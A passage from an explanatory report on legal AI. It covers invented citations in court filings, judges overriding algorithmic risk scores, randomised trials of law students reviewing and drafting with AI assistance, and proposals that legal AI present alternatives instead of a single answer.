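where *N* is the number of filings, *u* the share that people prepare with AI, *h* the share of those that still contain an invented citation when they reach the court, and *d* the share of these that someone notices and a judge writes about. The database gives only the product. If more people use AI, the count can rise even while each of them becomes more careful. In a sample of 1,600 American federal complaints that Williams cites, text that a detector flagged as AI-generated went from roughly 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026. An eighteenfold increase in *u* would multiply the count by eighteen with no change in anybody's habits. Detectors make mistakes and complaints are only one kind of filing, so this is an illustration and not an estimate. The share that people notice, *d*, has probably risen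 too, now that judges and opponents know what to look for.

Many of the people responsible are not practising lawyers. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, the barrister Lee (2026) provisionally classified 64 of 100 British entries as involving people or companies without a lawyer, or lawyers representing themselves. Another 18 involved lawyers or law-firm teams, and the rest were mixed or unclear. Some entries are only suspected or disputed, and Lee warns that the figures do not show which group makes more errors.

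Tests of the tools can measure how often they make errors, but the published tests are old. Studies from 2024 that Williams cites found that general-purpose models gave wrong answers to 58–82% of questions about case law, compared with 17–33% for the commercial research tools. These rates include errors other than invented cases, and models have improved greatly since then. Comparable recent figures are scarce. Goodman attributes the lack of reliable accuracy statistics to the confidentiality of legal material, and Williams reports that New York's state bar association has acknowledged that independent studies and benchmarks are not available. The tool at Pinsent Masons misdescribed at least four provisions in the spring of 2026, but that was a single conversation, and it became public only because it went wrong.

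### Laziness, ignorance, trust and delegation

Laziness is a plausible explanation for the Mississippi lawyers who let their signatures go on briefs they had not reviewed. It is much less plausible for the Pinsent Masons associate, who worked hard but spent nearly all that effort questioning the tool about a rule, when opening the rule would have been much less work.

It is believable that Schwartz didn't know what AI can do, since he was using ChatGPT within months of its release. Poulton also said in 2026 that she had been unaware of hallucinations, although her firm's AI policy described them by name. But ignorance cannot account for Wilson's bankruptcy filings, which she made after a federal judge had questioned her about the same problem. It also explains little about the associate, who had received five warnings. Robinson's mistake was a narrower kind of ignorance, which general training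 about hallucinations might not have corrected.

Misplaced trust explains more of the facts, but someone who trusted the Pinsent Masons tool completely would also have followed its advice to check. Mullen could not understand why a lawyer with such faith in the tool ignored its warnings. The associate accepted the output that supported the firm's application but ignored the advice to check, which would have taken time and might have undermined the application. Wanting the answer to be right may therefore have mattered as much as trusting the tool.

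Habit may also have contributed. Wilson had used her program for about six months by the time of the hearing, including for filings in other cases. If nobody had complained about those filings, her checking would have declined, according to Parasuraman and Manzey's account. The court record cannot confirm this, since nobody measured how carefully she worked at the start.

Delegation is the most consistent feature. In *Mata*, at Pinsent Masons and in Mississippi, at least one other lawyer signed or approved the document without opening the source. At Pinsent Masons and in Mississippi, these lawyers did not know that AI was involved, so they were trusting a colleague, which strictly speaking is not automation bias. A quotation from a rule normally means that somebody has looked at the rule, and Mullen accepted that the supervisors might have expected a qualified solicitor to have done so. Poulton's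 reliance on Cottee's approval also resembles the flight experiments, in which two-person crews missed as much as individuals did.

Disclosure would help with this part of the problem. Michael Kennedy of the law firm Addleshaw Goddard told Goodman that the firm's lawyers must say when they pass on AI-assisted work, confirm that they have checked it and be able to provide the sources. If Poulton had known where the passage came from, she would have had a reason to look up the rule. But this depends on the junior lawyer following the policy, and the Texas partner did not follow hers.

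### Errors that are harder to find

Invented authorities are the easiest AI errors to find because checking whether a case or rule exists requires almost no legal judgment. Mullen looked up the paragraph on the legislation website and in a practitioners' textbook, read the neighbouring rules and searched for some of the phrases. Opponents can do the same, as they did in *Mata* and the State Farm case. Software can also do much of this work.

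A real case that a brief misdescribes passes that test. Someone has to read the decision and compare it with the claim to find the error, and the disagreement may be a matter of degree. Shauncey Ridgeway, the plaintiff's local lawyer in Mississippi, checked every citation in her side's filings and found misrepresentations of law and a fake quotation, in addition to the cases the court had listed. Human writers also make such mistakes without AI. Goodman's article gives Pinsent Masons as an example of fabricated case law, though the invented text was a rule.

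The second Pinsent Masons letter shows what checking citations can miss. Poulton checked the provisions it mentioned, and they existed. She was puzzled by its reference to rule 12.37(5), but she was concentrating on giving the court an urgent explanation and let it through. The false part was the account of how the firm had reached its original position, which could not be checked in any database.

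Errors in contracts are even harder to catch. Goodman quotes David Howorth of the drafting-software company Avvoka, who describes a clause that is real and plausible but wrong for the deal. To spot it, a lawyer has to know what the client wants and what the rest of the contract does. There is also no judge or opponent checking citations, and the other side may benefit from the mistake. Alex Smith of the software company iManage told Goodman that such errors surface only when something goes wrong and the document is scrutinized, possibly years later.

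Charlotin's database therefore over-represents the errors that are easiest to prove. If firms respond to sanctions by running every citation through a checker, the count could fall while misdescribed cases and unsuitable clauses remain just as common.

### What offering options would have changed

With an option set, the AI gives several alternatives and the person must choose one or write another. This design would probably have done little for Schwartz, because ChatGPT had already supplied several cases, and choosing among invented cases is not useful. He needed a tool that retrieved real decisions, and such a tool could have given a single answer just as safely.

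The Pinsent Masons associate received options and followed part of the worse one. This is weak evidence against option sets in general, because the tool strongly recommended one option and both options assumed that the tool's description of the rule was roughly right. The second option also allowed the associate to file without checking. A better set, offered on 20 March, might have included the possibility that no express power existed and that the firm should drop its request for the liquidator's release. That would have matched what Poulton had found in her earlier search, and might have led her and the associate to discuss it. But the first letter offered the court a narrower order as a fallback and still used the invented rule as its main argument. And in April, when the tool recommended admitting the error, the associate asked for something else.

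Robinson needed to know whether anyone or anything had checked the citations. Three alternative arguments with unchecked citations would have left her just as mistaken. A label beside each case showing whether the software had found it in a named database would have addressed her error directly.

In Mississippi, software that offered a choice of arguments might have made Wilson think harder about her brief, but she could have chosen one without opening any cases. The Texas partner would have been choosing among results from software that, the judge found, she knew was not built for Mississippi law. The two local lawyers did not use the software, so they would have received one finished brief to sign whatever options it had offered their colleagues.

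## Judges who set aside computer risk scores

The lawyers in these cases accepted too much from a machine, but judges often reject a machine's advice. For more than twenty years, American courts have given judges computer-generated risk scores for defendants. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research and concludes that judges override these scores at high rates, and that the scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

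### What the judge receives

A risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another offence or miss a court date. Most tools add up weighted points for facts such as age and past convictions. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of American jurisdictions use for bail decisions, is based only on the defendant's age and eight facts about criminal history. It produces a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new offence, and a warning flag for violence. A local formula turns the scores and flag into a recommendation, such as release without cash bail. The judge may accept, modify or ignore the recommendation, as *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains.

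The usual measure of accuracy is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. Guessing would give a value of 0.5, and a perfect tool would give 1. A systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found values between 0.64 and 0.73 for six bail tools, so a judge who rejects a score may well be right.

### Sentencing in Virginia

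In July 2002 Virginia introduced a statewide risk-scoring tool for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences. The state wanted to keep a quarter of its nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison, and the tool recommended an alternative punishment for those with the lowest scores. The judge saw a ticked box on a cover sheet, just below the sentence range that the state's guidelines recommended. The score was on a later page.

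Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges followed the recommendation in only 44% of cases. Even so, defendants who scored just low enough to have the box ticked were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But overall incarceration did not fall. Judges apparently treated an empty box as a reason to be harsher, although the state had meant the tool only to reduce sentences. Reoffending did not fall either, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

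Judges departed from the scores in a consistent pattern. Being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's score, more than the nine points for five or more previous incarcerations. Judges were reluctant to sentence defendants more harshly for being young. Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) compares defendants who had the same score, guideline sentence and judge. Those under 23 received sentences about 23% shorter than older defendants, while Black defendants received sentences about 12% longer than others.

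The leniency towards young people may have been justified, because courts have long treated youth as reducing blame, and a sentence has to reflect blame as well as risk. The racial gap has no comparable justification, though unrecorded differences between cases could explain part of it. Adopting the tool did not measurably widen racial disparities across the state as a whole, but it did in the courts where the tool had the most influence.

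In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations. Fewer people would have gone to jail or prison, but young defendants would have received longer sentences, so whether the judges relied on the tool too little depends on how one weighs these two effects. The tool was also weak. Its accuracy was 0.579 on the measure above, and a more complex model that Stevenson and Doleac built from more data reached only 0.591.

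Attributing these sentences to judges alone is a simplification, because prosecutors negotiate many of them in plea deals. Garrett and Monahan found in *Judging Risk* that Virginia judges varied greatly in how they used the tool and were divided about whether they should use it.

### Scores that made judges more lenient

*The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) compares cases in Travis County, Texas, from just before and just after the county adopted its risk score policy overnight. Release without a financial bond rose by 6.5% and detention before trial fell by 8.5%, but neither effect lasted beyond two months. Violent crime by people awaiting trial did not increase, though there were some signs that nonviolent crime did.

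In both Virginia and Texas, the scores' influence on judges seems to have declined over time. If complacency were the main problem, judges should have relied on the scores more as they got used to them.

Evidence from Kentucky, however, suggests that recommendations do influence judges. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common. Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows official advice takes less of the blame if the defendant reoffends.

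Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders could only raise the top of the recommended sentence range, yet sentences for rape became about 24% shorter after its introduction. Stevenson and Doleac suggest the same explanation, that a judge who wanted to be lenient could now point to a low score. A judge who does this is relying on the score in a sense, but doesn't necessarily believe it is accurate.

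### Randomised trials in Wisconsin and Utah

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers gave judges the PSA in a randomly chosen set of cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. Judges went against the recommendation in just over 30% of cases. Seeing the recommendation increased their agreement with it by only 5.6 percentage points.

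To find out whether the score improved decisions, the researchers had to count two kinds of mistake. One is releasing someone who then commits an offence, which they could observe. The other is demanding cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it, which nobody can observe. Randomisation gets around this. Let *s* be the share of all defendants who would stay out of trouble if released without bail, and *g* the share whom the judge does release in this way and who do stay out of trouble. The share who face needless bail is then *s* − *g*. Chance decides which cases come with a score, so *s* should be the same with and without one, and

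change in needless bail = (*s* − *g*<sub>with score</sub>) − (*s* − *g*<sub>without score</sub>) = *g*<sub>without score</sub> − *g*<sub>with score</sub>

The unknown *s* cancels out, which leaves only things the researchers could count.

Seeing the score did not significantly change how often judges made either kind of mistake. Following the score automatically would have been harsher than the judges' decisions, with more needless bail. The judges' decisions were clearly better than following the score if one needless bail order is at least 1.78 times as bad as one release followed by an offence. Below that ratio, the data did not show which was better. An older language model, Llama 3, was also harsher than the judges when given the same facts as the PSA. Ben-Michael and colleagues used interim data and describe these results as an illustration of their method, so the final figures may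 differ.

In Utah, by contrast, judges were often stricter than the tool recommended. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a second randomised trial of the PSA, with 9,855 cases. The tool recommended release without cash bail in about two-thirds of them. The published shares imply that judges imposed cash bail in about 80% of those cases when they did not see the recommendation and about 72% when they did. Seeing a recommendation to release therefore changed some decisions, but judges still rejected most such recommendations.

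The judges may have noticed some real risks that the tool missed. Among defendants whom the tool would have released, and whose judges did not see its advice, 14.0% of those given cash bail were arrested again within two years, compared with 9.8% of those released without it. But bail can affect what people do later, and these raw figures can't separate that effect from the judges' skill in choosing who should get bail.

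### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases, rejecting 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. Unlike the judges in Virginia, they had no competing aims that could justify the overrides, because the law required them to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again.

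A lenient judge will release more defendants who reoffend than a strict judge of equal skill. To avoid confusing leniency with poor judgment, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm releasing the same share of defendants. They estimated what detained defendants would have done if released by extrapolating from the judges who released nearly everyone below a given score. They could do this because the city assigned judges to cases roughly at random, so different judges saw similar defendants.

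They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that nearly 70% did no better than they would have by overriding at random. On average, overriding raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, but the estimates are too imprecise to identify those judges reliably.

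The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on the facts the algorithm used. They differed in how they used other information. In a survey, they gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases. Years of experience made little difference, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

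These results seem to contradict the Wisconsin trial, where the judges did better than the tool, perhaps partly because the two studies measured different things. The Wisconsin analysis did not adjust for strictness, so a tool that recommended bail too often did badly even if it ranked defendants well. Angelova and colleagues compared only how well defendants were ranked. The studies also involved different tools and judges, and neither shows that judges in general are better or worse than algorithms.

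### How a lawyer with a chatbot differs

A sentencing judge has to answer a much broader question than the narrow one a risk score covers. This explains some of the departures in Virginia, but not those in Angelova's city, where the law made the judge's question almost as narrow as the tool's. A chatbot can answer the lawyer's whole question and give reasons, which leaves fewer obvious gaps for the lawyer to fill.

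Judges also have more to weigh against the computer's advice. In Dane County, they had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard from the defence about the defendant's job and family. Judges have usually decided many similar cases, whereas lawyers often ask a chatbot about a point because they have no view on it yet. However, the judges in Angelova's city generally decided before the hearing, from a report that included the score, so they may not have formed their own view of each defendant before seeing it.

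The public sees only one kind of bail mistake, because a defendant who commits a crime after release may appear in the news, but nobody can identify the detained defendants who would have done nothing wrong. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain. They returned to normal afterward, and missed court dates and new arrests changed little. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed judges in four large courts and likewise found that they used scores strategically, to manage competing pressures. Publicity can therefore lead judges to follow whichever advice is safer for them, and doesn't reliably make them more independent of the scores.

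The most important difference is probably how much work the tool saves. A risk score saves a judge almost none, because the judge still has to make the decision and can ignore the score without extra effort. In Virginia, a judge could disregard the ticked box without giving a written reason, provided the sentence stayed within the ordinary range. A lawyer who rejects a chatbot's draft has to write another one, which takes far more effort than supplying a single figure, the task that discouraged corrections in Beck's experiment. None of the studies of judges varied how much work the tool saved, so this explanation is untested. A closer comparison would be a tool that drafts the bail decision and its reasons for the judge to sign.

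### Why more doubt can make decisions worse

Legal professionals can accept wrong advice in one setting and reject correct advice in another. Making them more sceptical reduces the first error but can increase the second, so whether this helps overall depends on which advice they reject.

Suppose a tool chooses correctly between two options with probability *a*, and a person overrides it at random in a share *q* of cases. With only two options, rejecting a wrong answer always produces the right one, so the earlier formula for joint accuracy becomes

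*a*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *a*)*q* = *a* − *q*(2*a* − 1)

Overriding a tool at random lowers accuracy whenever the tool is right more than half the time. If the tool is right in 80% of cases and a person overrides it at random in 18% of them, accuracy falls to about 69%.

Errors are harder to correct in legal drafting, because the replacement for a wrong paragraph may also be wrong. The reviewer discussed earlier raised accuracy from 90% to 92.2%. If a stern warning on every page made that reviewer catch 60% of the errors instead of half, but spoil 10% of the right answers instead of 2%, accuracy would drop to 85.8% at the same repair rate. That is worse than the 90% from accepting everything.

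The warning in this example fails because it is the same on every page, so it doesn't show which answers are wrong. Offering several options could fail in the same way if the alternatives make a lawyer doubt a correct answer without helping them tell it from the others.

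## Law students tested with AI highlighting and AI recommendations

To tell whether an answer is right, a lawyer needs something to check it against. In two controlled experiments, researchers gave law students AI help that pointed to passages in the case documents. Both included students who worked without AI for comparison, which many of the medical studies did not.

### Highlighting and a one-sentence summary

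For *Building a Better Lawyer* (2024), Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues had 206 students from nine American law schools read three complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. Each student saw one of four randomly assigned versions of a web page, which showed the complaint alone, with AI highlighting, with a one-sentence AI summary, or with both. The students took part in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

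The AI belonged to Thomson Reuters, whose editors used it to summarise complaints. As it writes a summary, the model scores each word of the complaint by how strongly it influenced the summary. The researchers turned these scores into blue shading, darker for the more influential words. Nobody had trained the model to guide readers. Two of the four researchers worked for Thomson Reuters, though the university ETH Zurich funded the study under a contract that guaranteed academic freedom.

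The students answered multiple-choice questions about each complaint, which stayed on the screen beside the questions. They then rated whether the plaintiff should win and explained why. Those without AI took just over 22 minutes on average, and those with only highlighting took just under 16, about 30% less. The summary alone did not change the time. Students who had both were slower than those who had only highlighting, but the evidence for this difference is weak (p < 0.1).

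All four groups answered between 85% and 88% of the questions correctly. Highlighting didn't change how students rated the plaintiff's case, how much they wrote or how often they scrolled to the end of the complaint. Nielsen and colleagues call the groups' accuracy equivalent, meaning that any difference is smaller than half a standard deviation, which is about seven percentage points here. The study could therefore have missed a small loss of accuracy.

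### Why highlighting may keep people reading

The summaries were too short to help with these questions. One stated only that the defendant had wrongfully tried to collect a debt by giving the plaintiff false information. One question asked in which state the debt collector had an address for service, which the summary didn't include, so students had to read the complaint anyway. A longer summary might have saved time, but anyone who read only that would have missed whatever it left out.

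Highlighting reduces this risk because the whole text stays on the page, as Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman argue in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*. If the AI highlights the wrong sentence, the reader may still come across the right one a few lines later. Highlighting also leaves the reader to work out the answer from the text.

Some evidence supports this explanation. In a companion study with the same participants, students spent the same proportion of their time in each part of a complaint with and without highlighting, so it didn't seem to draw them away from the rest. They also did no better on questions whose answers the AI had highlighted. Nielsen and colleagues take this as a sign that the highlighting didn't work by giving away answers. But accuracy was already high, and students might have found the same answers sooner.

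The eye-tracking study of breast images gives a reason for caution. Readers using AI could still see the whole image, yet they missed more of the cancers it had not marked. The law students knew what to look for because they had been given questions, but a lawyer reading a complaint for anything unusual is more like the radiologist.

The time saved also depends on the kind of highlighting. In an earlier study by Norkute and colleagues, two trained employees checked AI summaries against the complaints. Shading based on the model's own numbers cut their time from 148 to 83 seconds per document, but highlighting the words that also appeared in the summary saved no time.

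The 2024 experiment cannot show whether the students over-relied on AI, because its AI output was good. All the complaints it used came from the 58 out of 100 whose summaries two lawyers had both rated ready to publish.

### A recommendation with its evidence

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI tool that gives an answer and makes real mistakes. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant does not respond. In Los Angeles, only 6% of defendants in debt collection cases respond, so there is usually no opponent to find mistakes in the plaintiff's papers. Court staff review up to 30,000 requests for these judgments a year and have about four minutes for each.

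The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment to a company that had bought the debt. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, 10% should have led to a smaller judgment, and 32% had errors that the company should have corrected before getting one.

Their tool, the Default Assistant, checks a case file against seven legal requirements, such as whether the company sued within four years of the last payment. It divides each requirement into smaller questions and answers each one "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" in four steps:

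1. Software converts the filings, which average about 55 pages, into text and retrieves the four or ten pages that seem most relevant to the question.
2. A language model, GPT-4.1, extracts the quotes and tables it needs from those pages.
3. Software looks for each extract in the original filings, replaces the model's version with the exact text, and discards any extract it cannot find.
4. The model uses the remaining extracts to write a recommendation and a short explanation with citations.

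For example, when asked whether the complaint stated the date of the last payment, the tool displayed "Satisfied", the date and the sentence quoted from page 2 of the complaint. The user could click the citation to see the page.

Here the model has to find the evidence before it writes its answer, because a tool that writes first and looks for sources afterwards may cite one that doesn't support what it wrote. The third step also keeps invented quotations from reaching the user. The false rule in the Pinsent Masons case would have failed the same test if the tool had searched for it in the real Insolvency Rules.

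These steps cannot prevent the model from misreading a genuine quote or overlooking a page. They also make some recommendations easier to check than others. A user can often confirm "Satisfied" by reading one passage, but "Not Satisfied" may mean that the model found no evidence, and then the user has to search the file for anything it missed.

### Students, the AI and both together

Worledge and colleagues recruited 66 law students, gave them 80 minutes of training, and had each review 12 cases with up to ten minutes per case. Some students saw the tool's recommendations and quotes, and others worked from the same files and checklist without them. Three research assistants had already labelled each case independently, and the study treated the answer that at least two of them chose as correct. The results come from 204 pairs of reviews, each with one review by an aided student and one by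 an unaided student.

| Requirement | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI | Time saved with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and suit filed in time | 78% | 87% | 88% | 34% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 31% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% | 18% |
| Debtor's agreement to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 7% |
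| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% | 30% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 24% |
| Average (accuracy calculated from the rows above) | 88% | 93% | 94% | 26% |

On average, the aided students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 25.9% less time on each requirement (about 37 seconds instead of 49). Their confidence rose slightly, but the increase could be due to chance.

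The AI alone was more accurate than the unaided students on every requirement, so most of the improvement could have come from students accepting its recommendations. Students with AI did better than the AI alone on six of the seven requirements, but only by about one point on average, and this difference was not statistically significant. On the seventh, they did slightly worse than the AI.

The AI saved the most time where students had to search many pages for a fact, such as a date or an address. It saved less on the chain of ownership, which takes more reasoning to check, and on the debtor's agreement, which is usually easy to find without help. This fits Sánchez's suggestion that AI helps more when checking an answer is easier than working it out.

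Much of the aided students' gain in average accuracy came from rejecting fewer valid cases. When unaided students rejected a case over the date of last payment, they were wrong 59% of the time, compared with 43% for aided students.

On the last requirement, whether the amounts matched, accuracy barely changed, but aided students caught 17 of the 18 real defects and unaided students caught only 11. The published rates imply that aided students also raised about 18 false alarms, five more than unaided students. The extra false alarms seem acceptable, because missing this kind of defect may lead the court to order a debtor to pay more than the complaint asked for.

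The evidence on the most serious defects is much more limited, because only 11 of the 204 pairs involved a defect that should have prevented judgment altogether. Unaided students caught eight of these, and aided students caught nine.

### When the AI was wrong

Nobody planted the errors in this experiment. The AI was wrong about 7% of the time, or in roughly 100 recommendations across the 204 pairs and seven requirements. This is closer to ordinary work than an experiment in which a third or half of the advice is wrong.

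Worledge and colleagues measured over-reliance by taking the cases in which the AI was wrong about a requirement and comparing how many the aided and unaided students got right. Suppose the AI was wrong in 20 cases, and unaided students were right in 16 of them and aided students in 13. The aided students would have accepted seven wrong recommendations, but only three of those mistakes would count as harm from the AI, because the unaided students also made four mistakes.

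Aided students caught most of the AI's mistakes, but they tended to get slightly fewer of the cases where the AI was wrong right than unaided students did. The gap was small for each requirement, and some requirements had only a few wrong recommendations. When the AI was right, aided students avoided many mistakes that unaided students made, and this gain was larger than the loss from over-reliance.

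The students also seem to have relied too little on the AI. By the formula for joint accuracy, people who caught half of the AI's mistakes and accepted everything else would have averaged about 96%. The aided students caught more than half but averaged 94%, so they must have rejected at least about 3% of the correct recommendations. This figure is approximate because it comes from rounded averages.

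The study did not measure how much the quotes helped, because no group received recommendations without them. Worledge and colleagues included quotes because, in earlier research, free-form explanations increased over-reliance and explanations that users could verify against evidence reduced it. A third group that saw only "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" would have shown whether quotes also reduce over-reliance in debt cases.

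### What would be different in court

The students had up to ten minutes per case, while court staff have about four. The average times suggest that unaided students spent nearly six minutes on the seven requirements and aided students a little over four. Court staff must check more than a dozen requirements in about four minutes, so they might open fewer of the cited pages and accept more wrong recommendations. But unaided reviewers would also miss more under the same time pressure, so the AI's advantage could grow or shrink.

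The unaided students probably also reviewed cases better than the court normally does. They had a checklist, which the court does not use as standard, and they rejected cases much more readily. The court had granted all 92 requests in a random sample of requests for default judgment, although six had defects that should have prevented it. For an overloaded court, the realistic alternative to AI may be a quick review that rarely rejects a request.

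Other features of the experiment may have made the students' decisions better or worse than those of court staff. The students were new to this work, while staff often have months of experience and feedback from judges. If a student ran out of time, the website marked the remaining requirements as satisfied. Four hours is also too short to develop the complacency that comes from seeing a tool be right week after week. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the Los Angeles court, which could show whether staff keep opening the cited pages.

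### Errors that remain in students' drafts

Drafting is harder to study because there is no list of correct answers. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised trial. Fifty-nine Minnesota law students completed four drafting tasks in the summer of 2023, two with GPT-4 and two without. The researchers graded the work on a four-point scale without knowing who had used AI.

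| Task | Grade without AI | Grade with AI | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 3.14 | 3.31 | 161 | 122 |
| Contract | 3.00 | 3.24 | 70 | 48 |
| Employee handbook section | 3.20 | 3.26 | 37 | 29 |
| Client memo | 2.92 | 2.85 | 244 | 216 |

AI saved time on every task, but only the contract grades improved by more than chance could explain. On the complaint and the contract, the weakest students gained the most and the strongest gained little or nothing. When asked which tasks GPT-4 had helped with, the students ranked them in exactly the order of the grade changes, without having seen their grades. They evidently knew which tasks the tool was generally weak at. But a student who knows that GPT-4 is poor at client memos still has to find the errors in a particular memo, and an overall grade does not show whether the student found them.

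*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial that did count errors, in which 127 students from Minnesota and Michigan worked on six tasks. According to *Law Quadrangle* (2025), each student did two tasks without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that plans before it answers, and two with Vincent AI, a legal tool that retrieves source material first. Both tools made the students significantly more productive on five of the six tasks.

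LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that both tools also improved the quality of four assignments, mainly by making them clearer, better organised and more professional. The evidence that they improved accuracy was mixed. Students' finished work contained 11 hallucinations with o1-preview and three with Vincent AI. Students completed about 254 assignments with each tool, so at most about 4% of the o1-preview assignments and 1% of the Vincent AI assignments contained a hallucination.

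LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports that students who used no AI made errors of this kind at about the same rate as students who used Vincent AI. An AI-assisted filing with three false citations may therefore be no worse than what the same people would have produced alone.

These counts still do not measure over-reliance, because the number of false citations in the finished work depends on both how many the tool produced and what share the students missed. Students who caught one of 12 false citations from o1-preview would have checked badly, and students who caught 189 of 200 would have checked very well, but both groups would have left 11 in their work. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to save the tool's output and compare it with what each student submitted.

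### Revising good work with AI

In a 2026 trial at Minnesota, Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz studied the effects of using AI at different stages. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes the design. About 100 students wrote a memo summarising an unfamiliar legal rule from five sources, half of them with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without AI, all the students then took a short closed-book test and wrote a second memo applying the rule to a client's problem. They then had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini.

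Students who used AI for the first memo did 50–70% better on it, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. They also did better on the second memo, which the law school presents as a sign that AI had strengthened their independent reasoning. But students could consult their first memo while they wrote the second, and those who had used AI had a better one to consult. The closed-book test is a better measure of what they had learned, and students who had used AI did no worse on it.

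The revision stage is the closest this trial comes to measuring whether students accept bad advice. Weak memos often improved, but strong ones sometimes got worse, which suggests that some students replaced good passages with poorer ones from the AI. Chance could explain part of this. Some memos score highly because of a lucky choice of argument or a generous grader, and they would tend to score lower the second time whatever the student did. Everyone revised with AI, so there was no unaided group from which to estimate the effect of chance.

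The long-term effects are less clear still. In *University of Texas Law Alters AI Policy to Stop Skills Loss* (Bloomberg Law, 2026), Julian Nyarko of Stanford Law School says that trials on deskilling conflict. In a Cornell study, students who used AI for one task did worse on later tasks and gave up sooner, but the Minnesota trial found no such harm.

Bad experiences with AI may teach students to check its output more. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, surveyed 380 Indian law students. Those who had seen fabricated citations several times reported verifying AI output more, averaging 4.2 on a 5-point scale, compared with 2.8 for those who had never seen one. The cause could also run the other way, since people who check more citations will find more fabricated ones.

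### Questions with a definite answer

No trial has yet given some practising lawyers an AI memo with known errors and others the same question without AI, then counted how many of those errors each group made. Courts need this kind of information. Williams found that the New York court system's AI rules call for error rates and lists of tools not to use, neither of which exists. The Los Angeles experiment provides error rates for one tool and one kind of case.

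The study also shows that a single recommendation can make people more accurate as well as faster, despite some over-reliance. The conditions were favourable, since each question had a definite answer, the evidence was in the file, and the tool showed the user where to find it. No document can confirm an AI's advice on whether to settle a claim, so the result may not extend to judgments of that kind. For questions that a document can answer, a set of options would have to outperform a recommendation with its evidence attached, which is harder than outperforming a recommendation alone.

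## The proposal that legal AI offer alternatives instead of one answer

Some legal decisions, such as which argument to lead with or how much risk to accept in a contract, depend partly on what the client wants. Several writers think legal AI should not start with a finished answer for such decisions. In the most precise version of the proposal, the software shows at least two alternatives that differ in ways that matter to the client, with the case for and against each. The lawyer must then choose one or write another before there is any final text.

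### Who proposes it

Martin (2026), in *The AI Law Professor*, sees a danger in AI first drafts besides the anchoring described earlier. The software has already selected the direction, framing and legal theory, and the draft doesn't show the alternatives. Martin compares this with a senior partner reviewing a junior's memo, who adds much of their value by noticing what the memo leaves out. The worry is therefore mainly about errors of omission.

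Martin's remedy is to ask the AI for three fundamentally different framings of the problem, each with its strongest argument and most serious weakness. The lawyer then asks the AI which framing best suits the client's goals, the audience and the stage of the case, and tells it not to draft anything yet. This question again leads the AI to recommend a single option, although the lawyer has already seen the others.

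Ken Adams, who writes manuals on contract drafting, starts from a different problem. Lawyers usually draft a contract by copying an old one, and so inherit choices made for another deal. In *Does Contract-Drafting AI Present the Same Risks As Medical AI?* (Adams on Contract Drafting), he imagines software that leads the drafter through a broad "decision tree" of possible terms, with guidance, and then quickly supplies the text. LegalSifter's *What to Use for Drafting Contracts* (2025) explains the reasoning, which is that a drafter has to know which terms are possible, choose among them and put them into words. Adams would have the software do the first and third of these tasks and leave the choice to the user.

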